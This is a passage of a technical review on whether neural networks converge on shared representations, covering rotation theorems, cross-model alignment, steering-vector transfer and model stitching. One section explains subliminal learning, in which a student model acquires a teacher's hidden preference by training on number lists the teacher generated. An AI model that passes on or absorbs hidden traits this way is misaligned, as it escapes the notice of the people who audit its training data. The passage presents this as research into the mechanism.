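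Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for one kind of training, a rotation must relate two networks' representations. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns to give similar vectors to two views of the same thing, while a second rule keeps all the vectors from collapsing to one point. Suppose two networks learn from different media, but their training pairs link the same states of the world equally often. Their training problems are then mathematically equivalent, and if the solution is unique up to rotation, their representations can differ only by a rotation. The theorem assumes perfect training and doesn't cover other types of network, including ordinary language models.

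### Where models disagree

In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) looked for one space that would fit five small models: four transformers from different organisations and Mamba, a state-space model. They averaged each model's hidden states over the tokens of short texts, kept 100 principal components, and rotated all five models toward their common average. They then took a new text's vector from one model and checked whether the nearest vector from another model belonged to the same text. With 32 texts to choose from, random guessing would be right 3% of the time.

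At the final layer, the shared space picked the right text 91 to 93% of the time, compared with 82 to 85% for separate linear maps between each pair of models. In the middle layers, it was right 26 to 40% of the time, compared with 56 to 67% for the separate maps. The shared space also did well at the input, but Gabriel and colleagues discount this because the models receive the same words there. Its accuracy was 90% on unseen commands and lists, with ten texts to choose from, but only 30% on mathematical expressions.

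The strong result at the final layer is expected of models that make similar predictions. The weak result in the middle layers is evidence against the rotation claim for raw hidden states, but weaker evidence against the linear claim. In the four transformers, two directions account for at least 98% of the variance through much of the middle, so they dominate any comparison by angle, and a rotation cannot shrink them. The fits also used only 128 texts. Murphy and Brostow used 6,000 words and lens vectors, and found that rotations worked at least as well in the middle layers as near the end.

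In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the direction from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", is the same in two models after a rotation fitted on other examples. These directions are closer to what steering uses. They compared 44 vision and language models, and the table gives the average cosines.

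| Pair of models | Directions between concepts | Directions between single examples | Positions of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Two vision models | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Vision and language | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Shang and colleagues conclude that models share the directions between concepts rather than the concepts' positions. Much of this contrast could arise because the positions include each model's average hidden state, which can point in any direction, while subtracting one position from another removes that average. Suppose two concepts lie at $(5,1)$ and $(5,-1)$ in one model and at $(-5,1)$ and $(-5,-1)$ in the other. The cosine between the two positions of each concept is −0.92, but the direction from the second concept to the first is $(0,2)$ in both models.

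The score of 0.91 is still impressive, and networks with random weights score near zero. It supports the linear claim more than the rotation claim, because Shang and colleagues first rescale each model's hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions. They average over many examples of each concept, which removes detail on which models may differ. They also find a component of each model's hidden states that does not line up with those of the other models. They interpret this component as reflecting abilities specific to the model, such as the fine visual detail in DINO, a vision model trained on images alone.

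Steering directions also have model-specific parts. These parts may explain subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait, such as its teacher's preference for cats, by training on lists of numbers the teacher generated. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* distinguishes two kinds of effect that a steering vector has. A vector for cats makes a model talk about cats, but it also slightly shifts which numbers the model tends to generate, and those shifts depend on the model. A student that learns to imitate the shifts acquires the vector and therefore the preference for cats.

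To test this, the researchers found separate vectors for ten traits in Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 3 7B. They steered each model with its own vector for each trait and measured whether it became better at predicting text that one of the two models had written under the influence of that trait. Steering reliably helped a model predict its own text. But steering OLMo made it worse at predicting numbers Qwen had written, and did not change how well it predicted answers in which Qwen openly expressed the trait.

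The experiment used no map, so the result doesn't bear on whether one model's vector could be converted into the other's. It does bear on the causal claim, because even the right direction for a trait in each model has different consequences elsewhere. The lack of any effect on the openly expressed traits is harder to explain, since steering toward cats should help with text about cats. Steering strength or differences in how the two models phrase things may partly explain it.

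### When a map fits without shared content

A working map between two networks doesn't necessarily mean that they represent the same things. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) used a small trainable layer, called a stitch, to join the early layers of one image network to the late layers of another. Many researchers had taken a successful stitch as a sign that both networks capture similar information.

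Smith and colleagues trained one network to recognise colours from plain coloured squares and another to recognise handwritten digits in grey. After they trained a stitch to turn each colour into a digit, the combined network sorted the squares with 100% accuracy, though the squares contain no digits. They also stitched a network trained on ordinary photographs to one that recognises birdsong. The combined network classified photographs from ten classes with 88% accuracy, while the birdsong network scores 78% on its own task. They reached 100% accuracy even with random noise, by generating a cluster of random vectors for each class of photograph and feeding them through a stitch into the later layers of a photograph classifier.

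They attribute these results to clustering rather than a shared understanding of reality. If a network sorts its inputs into ten tight clusters, a matrix can usually map their centres to any ten points in the other network. Accuracy fell when they added noise that blurred the clusters. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the results to the method's failure to account for invariances, which are changes in an input that a network ignores. For example, the colour network would ignore a change of digit, and ordinary stitching doesn't test for this.

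The objection applies fully to steering maps fitted on examples of the concept they are meant to transfer, because these maps can also match one model's clusters to the other's. It is much weaker against maps fitted on neutral text or unrelated words. Smith and colleagues tested their stitches on the same classes they trained them on, whereas these maps must transfer a concept absent from their training data. If the two models arranged concepts in unrelated ways, the transfer would fail, as it does with maps fitted on shuffled pairs. Such maps may still match only broad topics, though, and carry a specific concept only to roughly the right region.

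### Shared text or a shared world

Even a real correspondence between language models could come from similar training text. Developers train models on much the same web pages, books and code, and two models that learn the same patterns of words would resemble each other whether or not those patterns reflect reality.

Murphy and Brostow tested a simple version of this explanation by removing from each model's table of lens vectors whatever they could predict from GloVe vectors and from how often words occur together. CKA fell only from 0.78 to 0.72, so simple co-occurrence accounts for little of the agreement. But texts also share grammar, stock phrases and lines of argument, so shared text could still be the cause.

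Image classifiers trained without text partly avoid the problem. Vectors transferred between them and language models kept 20 to 23% of the native effect, which shared sentences cannot explain. But the classifiers' categories come from English words, and the intended category shared about two thirds of the effect with its close relatives.

Experiments by Balestriero and LeCun suggest that how closely a language model resembles a vision model depends on its training objective as well as its text. They trained small text networks on captions of the same photographs, with different objectives, and measured each network's neighbour overlap with a separately trained image network. A network that learned to match different captions of one photograph scored 0.062. One that learned to predict the next token scored 0.042, or 0.043 if it read two captions of the same photograph together. They argue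 that next-token prediction relates texts through shared wording because it only links the beginning of a document to its continuation, whereas two matched descriptions of a scene have only the scene in common.

The difference persists on a larger scale. With text from 940 million web images, a caption-matching network with 109 million parameters reached an overlap of 0.184 with DINOv2, compared with 0.154 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Part of this advantage comes from images, because the training requires knowing which captions belong to the same picture, and for the web images a captioning model that could see the pictures wrote two of the three texts. The results still count against the idea that any sufficiently large model will converge regardless of how it was trained.

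Shared text and a shared world overlap as explanations. Huh and colleagues argue that text has the statistics it does because people write about a world in which some things occur together. For example, arranging colours by how often they appear near each other in photographs gives roughly the same arrangement that language models learn from text, and both resemble human perception. If they are right, the world shapes a model partly through text.

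Similarity scores cannot show which of two things a model represents when the two occur together. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem, in which correlations alone do not determine which of the two an internal state stands for. For example, a direction that is active whenever a text concerns dogs could represent dogs or the way people write about dogs. Two models trained on the same text would have matching directions in either case, and a vector would transfer between them equally well.

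Varying the training data could distinguish between the explanations better than another similarity score. Researchers could train one pair of language models on texts with no sources in common, such as fiction for one model and technical manuals for the other, and a second pair on samples of the same collection. If vectors for everyday concepts transferred as well within the first pair as within the second, shared text could not be the main reason that transfers succeed. Existing models are poorly suited to this comparison because their developers rarely publish what they trained on, and some models have learned from the outputs of others.
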